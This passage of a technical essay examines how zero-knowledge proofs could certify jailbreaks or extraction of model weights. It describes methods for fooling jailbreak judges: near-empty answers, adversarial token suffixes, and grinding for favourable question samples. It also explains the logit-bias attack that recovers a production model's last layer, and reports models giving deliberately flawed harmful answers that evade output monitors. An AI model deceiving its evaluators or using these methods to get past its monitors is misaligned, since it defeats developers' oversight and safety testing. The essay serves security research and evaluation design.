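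For the last column, Gao left the harmful text unchanged and added something harmless around it. Adding an opening sentence that refused to help reversed between 39 and 88 per cent of the general-purpose models' verdicts. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, had found a similar weakness in other judges, and HarmBench's classifier was the most robust in their tests too.

The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of attack. Davis and colleagues put the same yes-or-no question to three judge models, and one attack's measured success rate was 6, 10 or 88 per cent depending on the judge. The attack used the judge while searching for prompts, so the three runs didn't produce identical answers. *MultiBreak* (2026) compares two judges with human labels. The GPT-based judge raised fewer false alarms than Llama Guard, which marked many harmless answers as unsafe, but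 it agreed less with the human labels overall.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) is probably the study most relevant to zero-knowledge proofs. The researchers used five attacks to send 100 HarmBench requests to four open-weight models. They kept only answers that a trained version of the StrongREJECT judge had scored as harmful, and collected human labels for 6,642 of them. By the paper's counts, people considered 1,437 of these answers harmful, or 22 per cent, though the percentages printed beside the counts appear to be swapped. On a sample of 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, four other judges did little better than chance. When the models had received undisguised requests, HarmBench's classifier was right 45 per cent of the time for one model and 58 per cent for another.

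Gao measured 90 per cent accuracy for the same classifier. Much of the difference probably arises because Schwinn and colleagues tested judges only on answers that another judge had already rated harmful. A prover selects answers in a similar way, since those that fail the test never appear in the proof.

Using several judges helps up to a point. In Yang's test, when three models unanimously called an output harmful, they were almost always right. But Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

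Davis and colleagues propose a more cautious judge. A model reads only the answer and reconstructs a request that the answer would satisfy. The judge then writes five decoys, which resemble the original request but ask for something different. In five comparisons, it decides whether the reconstruction, a decoy, or neither matches the original. The answer counts as harmful only if the judge chooses the reconstruction in most of the comparisons.

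On a scale from 0 to 1, this judge's average error was at most 0.012 on refusals but 0.425 on substantive harmful answers. For a proof, missed jailbreaks are less of a problem than false alarms, because a verifier can lower the pass mark to allow for misses but can't read the answers to find false alarms. However, each verdict takes at least seven runs of the judge model, and the researchers warn that an attacker might be able to optimise against it.

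### Searching for the judge's mistakes

If the judge is public and fixed, a prover can run it in private as often as necessary. If it wrongly accepts one in 1,000 worthless answers, the prover can expect to find one that passes after about 1,000 tries. The proof will show only that the judge accepted the answer. Trail of Bits forged its quantum proof in much the same way.

This can happen without intent to cheat. Best-of-N, one of the attacks that Schwinn and colleagues tested, tries up to 10,000 variations of a prompt and keeps the output that a judge scores as most likely to be harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of any attack before the researchers corrected for the judge's false alarms, and the lowest afterwards.

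A cheating prover could do better by deliberately searching for worthless answers that pass. *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses such a search to answer suspected jailbreaks with harmless text that looks like the output of a successful one. One model writes the text, a second judges it and explains what reveals it as harmless, and the first rewrites it until the judge accepts it or the attempts run out. The attacker's own judge then tends to accept the text too, so the attacker stops searching. In tests on six models, this defence lowered attack success rates by up to 94 percentage points.

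An almost empty answer can sometimes fool a model acting as a judge. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that two large open-weight models wrongly accepted the answer "Thought process:" in 60 to 90 per cent of cases. A specialised judge accepted a single blank space as the answer to 66.8 per cent of the problems in a maths test. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) described a "null model" that achieved high win rates by giving the same irrelevant output to every question. None of these judges was used to detect harm, so the rates for jailbreak judges could be quite different.

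HarmBench's classifier resisted Gao's harmless additions, but its weights are public. Gao used them to calculate 20 tokens of nonsense that, when added to a harmful answer, changed the verdict from "harmful" to "not harmful" in 21 of 30 cases. A cheating prover would need the opposite change. The same method would presumably work for that, though the prover would also have to get the model to output the nonsense.

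Even an honest finder may unknowingly hold a worthless answer. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but contain subtle, deliberate errors. These answers fooled every output-based monitor tested, but linear probes, which calculate a weighted sum of a model's internal values, detected them reliably. A proof of inference already covers those values, so adding a probe to the predicate should take little extra work. Nobody seems to have tried this, and a prover could search for prompts that also fool the probe.

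A live verifier can make such searches harder by keeping the judge secret until the finder has committed to the prompt. This works only if the finder can't predict the secret judge's mistakes from those of public judges, but evidence suggests that judges share mistakes. A trusted expert could also read a random sample of the accepted answers without seeing the prompt. If half of the answers were worthless, the chance that a sample of 20 contained none of them would be about one in a million. The expert would see some dangerous text, and perhaps clues to the method.

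### Sealed answers

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes a test that doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. Experts write questions on a dangerous subject and hash the answers. An auditor sends each expert the others' questions, collects hashes of those answers too, and discards any question that too few experts answered or for which the hashes differ. The auditor then publishes the remaining questions with the hashes. Anyone who already knows an answer can hash it and check that it matches, but the published hashes don't directly reveal the answers.

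For a jailbreak proof, the predicate would be that the hash of the model's answer matches the published hash, so optimised nonsense can't pass. The predicate should also fix where the answer appears, for example after the words "The answer is". Otherwise the model could pass by listing every plausible answer.

Hashes also require exact wording, so comparing them works for the standard name of a chemical but not for a set of instructions. A model that supplies the right name may still get the procedure wrong. And a finder who knows the answer could put it in the hidden prompt and have the model repeat it, unless the verifier chooses the question after the prompt is fixed.

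Short answers are easier to guess. Bricman recommends a deliberately slow hash that takes about a minute on one processor core. At that rate, trying 10,000 chemical names would take a week on one core, or less than two hours on 100. A language model could shorten the search further by ranking the guesses. The slow hash would also burden an honest prover, who has to prove the hash calculation inside the circuit.

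### Harmless stand-ins

Another approach is to forbid something harmless and test whether a method can get around the ban. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024), the forbidden output is the word "purple". A circuit can check for six letters without a judge, but even this check needs care, because one output in the paper mixes capital and small letters and another splits the word in two.

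In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested jailbreaks with maths questions so that they could also check whether the answers were correct. They instructed a Llama model to refuse these questions, which it did 99.6 per cent of the time, and then tried to jailbreak it. Several methods got answers, but some made the model much worse at maths. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 92 per cent compared with the unrestricted model. A proof showing only that the model had stopped refusing would not have revealed this loss of accuracy.

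To test a developer's own safeguards, researchers rewrote ordinary maths problems with sinister subjects, so that "1 + 1" became "1 bomb + 1 bomb". Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8 per cent of these questions. Two jailbreak methods got answers more than 99 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26 per cent compared with similar questions about harmless subjects such as unicorns.

An arithmetic question about bombs suits a zero-knowledge proof because its numerical answer is safe to publish. The hidden prompt must still include the original question, since replacing "bombs" with "apples" would produce the right number without overcoming any safeguard. Success on such questions is only indirect evidence that an attack would work on requests for help with weapons. Some developers guard against those requests with separate classifiers, which a sum about bombs may never trigger.

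### One success or a working method

A single success may be luck, or the finder may have tuned the prompt to one question. To show that a method works in general, the finder has to fix the prompt before anyone chooses the questions, and then prove a claim like this:

> I know a prompt *x* such that judge *J* accepts model *M*'s answers to at least 65 per cent of the questions q₁ to qₙ when *x* precedes each question.

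Suppose a developer would pay for a method that works on 80 per cent of questions but not for one that works on 50 per cent. The 65 per cent threshold is halfway between them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, says that the average of *n* independent trials exceeds the true rate by *t* or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²). Here *t* is 0.15, so the chance that the weaker method passes is at most

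> exp(−0.045n)

The same limit applies to the chance that the stronger method fails through bad luck. For 20 bits of confidence, the limit is 2^−20, or about one in a million. That gives n = 20 × ln 2 / 0.045, or about 310 questions, of which the judge must accept at least 202.

This is enough with a live verifier. In a published proof, a hash of the finder's commitment to the prompt determines the questions. The commitment needs random padding, because otherwise anyone could test a guess at the prompt by hashing it. Changing the padding changes the questions but not the model's behaviour, so the finder can grind, trying different padding until the questions are favourable.

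A cheat could therefore run the prompt once on every question in the pool, note where it succeeds, and keep trying new padding until the hash picks mostly those questions. If the model's answers don't depend on a random seed, each attempt takes some hashing and a few hundred lookups instead of hundreds of model runs. With 310 questions, a method that works half the time would pass after roughly 20 million attempts, which an ordinary computer could make in minutes. Raising the margin to 128 bits prevents this but takes about 1,970 questions. At the rate estimated earlier for a 32-billion-parameter model and judge, proving them would take about 100 GPU-hours and cost about $250.

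HarmBench's public pool has only 400 questions, so it is simpler to prove the result on all of them, and then the finder can't grind for a favorable sample. But the finder can still tune the prompt to those 400 questions or include some of the answers in it. A live verifier can prevent this by writing new questions after the finder has committed to a prompt.

The judge's ordinary errors also increase the number of questions a proof needs. With the error rates that Gao measured for HarmBench's classifier, a method that works 50 per cent of the time would appear to work 57 per cent of the time, and one that works 80 per cent of the time would appear to work 81 per cent of the time. Moving the threshold to 69 per cent would keep it about halfway between the two apparent rates. A live proof would then need about 470 questions and a published one about 2,930.

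These figures assume that nobody has searched for the judge's mistakes. If a prover can get worthless answers past the judge 80 per cent of the time, adding more questions will only make the false result look more certain.

### Who should write the test

A finder who chose the judge could pick one with a weakness they knew how to exploit. A developer has the opposite incentive and could make the test so strict that almost no real jailbreak would pass. A government institute is probably a better choice, as it is for checking serious jailbreaks.

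Whoever writes the test should also publish its error rates, because a bounty program could pay for worthless answers that pass. Gao recommends measuring a judge's precision and recall on human-labelled answers and attacking the judge before trusting its results.

A detailed rubric for identifying harmful outputs can itself be harmful. Nikolić and colleagues point out that telling a good bomb design from a bad one takes considerable expertise. A rubric that supplied this expertise would have to list the materials, steps and mistakes to look for, so it would also serve as partial instructions. Bricman raises the same objection to publishing answer keys on subjects such as bioterrorism. A vague rubric reveals less, but answers that are confident nonsense are more likely to pass.

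The danger remains if a trained classifier replaces the written rubric. If the classifier could tell good instructions from bad ones, someone could keep revising a draft until its score improved. A sealed answer gives no such feedback, because even an almost correct guess has a completely different hash.

If the institute kept the rubric private and published only its hash, the finder couldn't run the judge without the institute's help, and everyone else would have to trust the institute's description of what the test measures. For the most dangerous subjects, letting the institute's experts read the answers would probably be simpler. Zero-knowledge proofs seem better suited to harmless stand-ins for those subjects, whose questions and answers anyone can read.

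## Proving that a model's parameters were extracted

A circuit can check whether someone has extracted a model's parameters by comparing the extracted values with the correct ones, so the proof doesn't need a judge. But only the developer of a closed model has the correct values, so no one else can make this comparison.

In the best-documented case, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models and the hidden dimension of three others, using queries that any customer could have sent (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024).

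### How answers reveal the last layer

A language model turns a prompt into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The length of this list, called the hidden width, roughly indicates the model's total size. The last layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

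Suppose a model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens, with W = [1 1; 0 1; 1 2; 2 1]. Three prompts produce the hidden states (2, 1), (−1, 2) and (5, 0). A customer who sees only the logits gets this:

| Token | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 5 | 0 | 10 |

Answer 3 is twice answer 1 minus answer 2. Every later answer will also be a combination of the first two, because the model calculates all four logits from only two numbers. The table therefore has rank 2, however many columns the customer adds, and the customer can learn the model's width from the rank. The customer can also see that C = A + B and D = 2A − B in every answer.

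The first two answers, put side by side, form the matrix W·G, where G is the 2 × 2 matrix of the two hidden states. The customer knows this product but can't separate W from G. Carlini and colleagues prove that more queries wouldn't help, because a model with a different W and matching changes in its earlier layers would give identical answers. The attack therefore recovers W only up to a change of basis.

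Real answers contain rounding errors, which give the table a higher rank than it should have. The researchers therefore used singular value decomposition, which measures how much the answers vary in each independent direction, and looked for a sudden drop in that variation. For Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model with a width of 2,048, the drop came after 2,047 directions. For the smallest GPT-2, which has a width of 768, the attack gave 757 because the model uses only 757 directions at its usual precision.

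OpenAI didn't show customers the logits. It showed the logarithms of the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and let customers add a bias of up to 100 to any token's logit. Adding a large bias B to four tokens pushes them into the top five alongside the model's own favourite. If *y* is a log-probability in the reply and *z* is a logit, then

> z(token) − z(favourite) = y(token) − y(favourite) − B

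Each query therefore reveals four logits relative to the favourite's, and a full answer from a model with 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries.

### Costs, confirmation and repairs

| OpenAI model | Width | Finding the width | Extracting the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
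| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI gave permission in advance and confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. For ada and babbage, the extracted matrices matched the real ones to within 0.0007 after the researchers corrected for the change of basis. The paper is inconsistent about whether they extracted the whole layer from the other three models. According to the text, this worked on all five models, but according to a note to the results, the researchers didn't attempt it on the last three, to protect the weights.

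OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish the widths of the gpt-3.5 models, and they deleted the data. According to their announcement, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they had notified the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its service after the standard 90 days, and on 3 March 2024 OpenAI stopped letting the bias that customers set affect the log-probabilities it displays. The attack is still possible, but the best version that doesn't use log-probabilities needs about 3.7 queries per logit instead of 0.25. Anthropic wasn't vulnerable, because it had never let customers set a bias.

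Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected almost 6,000 full answers from a version of gpt-3.5-turbo and saw the drop somewhere between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two and every faulty answer can add a dimension. About 504 faulty answers would explain the difference. OpenAI could check the guess against the true width, but it hasn't published that number, so the guess is unconfirmed.

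### Attacks since 2024

Later work has recovered more from a model's answers, but mostly under conditions that customers of a closed model don't have. Most models scale the hidden state to a fixed length just before the last layer, so all the hidden states lie on a sphere. W stretches this sphere into a high-dimensional ellipse. Finding the ellipse would reveal W up to a rotation, which leaves about half as many unknowns as before. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, did this for a model with a width of 64. They estimate that the queries alone would cost about $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters, and that the calculation for the larger model would then take thousands of years.

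Hiding the probabilities isn't a complete defence either. In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) approximated the last layer of a small Pythia model using only the order in which it ranked the tokens. A service that lets customers ban tokens can reveal this order unintentionally, because a customer can ban the top token, ask again, and continue down the list.

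*Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (Zheng, Chen and Dong, December 2026) describes the most complete extraction. The researchers recovered every effective parameter of a transformer block, the unit that language models stack in layers. Their largest block had just over a million parameters, and in the coarsest number format they tested, the copy's outputs were within 0.8 per cent of the original's. But the blocks were synthetic, and the attacker could feed in any list of numbers and read the block's raw output. A commercial service accepts only text and returns the result of dozens of successive blocks. Zheng and colleagues also cite a November 2026 attack on several layers at once, which has worked only on small synthetic models and with far more precise arithmetic than real services use. There seems to be no published extraction of a whole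 production language model.

### Matching a commitment

Nobody seems to have built a zero-knowledge proof of extraction. The existing proofs about ownership work the other way round. In *ZKROWNN* (2023), for example, a model's owner proves that a model contains the owner's watermark without revealing how the watermark works. An extractor would have to prove something else, and the most direct claim refers to a commitment that the developer published before the theft:

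> I know a matrix M such that M = W·G for some invertible matrix G, where W is the model's last layer, which the developer committed to.

(Without the word "reversible", a matrix of zeros would qualify, because G could be all zeros too.)

An ordinary hash of W wouldn't work, because the finder has only W·G and can't calculate the hash of W from it. The developer could instead hash something that a change of basis doesn't affect, such as the relations C = A + B and D = 2A − B. Anyone who has extracted the layer can work out the same relations.

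Rounding errors would prevent a single hash of all the relations from matching. The model babbage-002 has a vocabulary of 101,281 tokens, so its relations contain about 153 million coefficients. If one in a million came out differently, about 150 would be wrong. Hashing the coefficients in blocks of 50 would tolerate some errors. Even if one coefficient in 1,000 came out differently, about 95 per cent of the blocks would still match, and the finder could prove in zero knowledge that at least 90 per cent did.

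The developer has to cooperate only before the theft, but it has little reason to do so. A dishonest developer could also commit to the wrong matrix, which would make every genuine proof fail. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how an owner could prove that a published fingerprint comes from the model's parameters. A similar proof could cover the relations, though the developer would also have to show that customers' queries go to the model with those parameters.

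The finder's most likely deception is about where the matrix came from. An employee who copied the file could make the same proof without extracting anything. The proof reveals little beyond the theft, but the number of blocks reveals the width unless the developer adds dummy blocks.

### Predicting new answers

If there is no commitment, the finder could show that the extracted parameters predict what the model will do:

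> I know parameters that give model M's answers to questions that someone else chose.

This claim is easy to fake, because anyone with an account can send the questions to the model and pass on its answers.

The last layer alone can't answer a prompt, but it can complete a partial answer. If a verifier reveals that A = 2 and B = 7, someone who knows the relations can work out that C = 9 and D = −3. Finlayson and colleagues showed in 2024 that in a real model, a set of logits equal in number to the hidden width determines all the rest. A cheat who knew the prompt could instead query the model for the missing values. Keeping the prompt secret may not prevent this, since there are only about 100,000 possible one-token prompts. For longer prompts, *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) shows that as many log-probabilities as the hidden width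 contain all the information in the final hidden state, which a cheat could use to reconstruct the prompt.

A proof of inference would stop a cheat from passing on the real model's answers. The finder would commit to a set of weights before the verifier chose the questions, then prove that those weights produced the answers. But as *Hollow-LLM Attack* explains, such a proof is valid if any weights that open the commitment give the right output. Here the finder chooses which weights to commit to, so they could belong to an imitation trained on the real model's answers.

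A strict pass mark wouldn't reliably exclude imitations. Most proof systems use a fixed-point copy of the model, which sometimes chooses a different token from the original, so the verifier would have to accept some disagreement even from genuine stolen weights. A good imitation might agree with the original just as often.

A better test would ask for something that is hard to get from the model's answers alone. *What Your Model Threw Away and Why You'll Want It Back* (2026) proposes a challenge in which the prover receives one input and must find a different input that gives exactly the same output. This is much easier with gradients, which show how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. Anyone who has the parameters can calculate them. The test was designed to identify models, and it would help only a finder who had extracted nearly all the parameters.

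A prediction test only requires the developer to keep the model available, because the verifier can collect the true answers as a customer. A proof of inference would also make the model's architecture public, which the developer may have kept secret.

### Signed answers with a low rank

The finder could also use the answers themselves as evidence:

> I know *n* answers, all signed by the provider, that lie in a space of dimension *h*.

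The circuit would check the signatures and that the table of answers is, apart from small rounding errors, the product of two matrices whose inner dimension is only *h*. If the answers cover the whole vocabulary, this also proves possession of the last layer up to a change of basis, because any *h* independent answers form a copy of W·G.

The signatures prevent the finder from inventing answers, but the finder can still choose which answers to use. Three answers always have a rank of three or less, so *n* has to be much larger than *h*. A finder could also send almost identical prompts, whose answers vary in only a few directions, to make a large model appear tiny. The verifier should therefore choose the prompts, or they should be derived from a hash.

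A developer can mislead the finder too. Carlini and colleagues describe how to add extra columns to W and multiply them by random noise, keeping their contribution so small that the model's predictions hardly change. They made the smallest GPT-2 look 1,024 wide instead of 768. A finder who attacked such a model could produce a valid proof of the wrong width.

This approach depends on the provider more than the others do. No major developer seems to sign its replies, and in 2025 Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still giving log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models. A notary could replace the signature, but finding ada's width took up to 2 million queries, and notarizing them all with TLSNotary would mean uploading about 10 terabytes if each request were half a kilobyte.

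Zero knowledge would protect the answers and the matrix, but the statement publishes the model's width, *h*, which OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues to withhold.

### When private confirmation isn't enough

For an honest finder, letting the developer check the extracted parameters privately is usually better than any of these proofs. The developer already has the parameters, so the finder doesn't need to hide them from it, and the comparison takes minutes. The developer could probably also work out the method from its logs, which would show thousands of short random prompts with large biases.

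A public proof would be more useful if the developer denied the theft or refused to answer, because customers and regulators might then want to know whether the weights were still secret. The 2026 paper on token rankings describes a test for exact copies that doesn't need the developer's help, as long as the developer's service reveals the rankings. A model with a narrow last layer can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible rankings, so anyone can collect a few from the service and check whether the supposedly stolen last-layer matrix could have produced them. The check takes two to three minutes per ranking for a model with 8 billion parameters.

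The test is very strict. After one training step that changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, the Pythia model could no longer produce any of the 100 full rankings that Finlayson and colleagues tried. The test can therefore expose fake leaks, but it would probably also reject a genuine extraction, since even Carlini's matrices had errors larger than those weight changes.

The same check could work in zero knowledge with a hidden matrix, provided the finder commits to the matrix before seeing the rankings. Otherwise, if there were no more rankings than columns, a cheat could fit every ranking perfectly by building a matrix with one column for each.

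Finlayson and colleagues suggest another arrangement, in which the law requires developers to give their model's ellipse to a trusted third party. If a developer denied that its model had produced a harmful answer, the third party could check whether the answer's log-probabilities lay on the ellipse. If the third party also held W, it could settle disputes about extraction without a zero-knowledge proof.

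### Having the parameters or having a method

None of these statements shows how the finder got the parameters, which could have come from an attack, a bribe or a stolen laptop. The developer needs to know which, because changing what the service reveals won't stop a thief who has access to the servers. Other developers need to know whether the same attack would work on their models.

A finder who wants to prove possession of a method has to prove something about a program:

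> I know a program that recovers the last layer of a model it has never seen, using at most *q* queries.

This avoids the problem of who holds the correct numbers, because the verifier can supply the model. The finder first commits to the program. The verifier then generates a small model with random weights, and the finder proves in a zkVM that the hidden program, given only the model's answers, produced the right matrix. The weights can be public, because the program was fixed before they were generated and so can't contain them. The developer of the real target doesn't have to take part.

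The proof would have to cover every query the program makes to the test model, so that model would realistically have to be small. Success on a small model wouldn't show that the attack works on a commercial service, which may hide the log-probabilities or limit the number of queries. For example, Zheng and colleagues' attack would pass a test that allowed arbitrary numbers as input, but nobody could use it on a chatbot.

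The limit *q* could also reveal the method. If a program needs only slightly more full answers than the model's width, a mathematician would immediately think of matrix rank. The method might not have stayed secret for long anyway, since Finlayson and colleagues found the same attack independently while Carlini's team was still waiting for the companies to fix the vulnerability.
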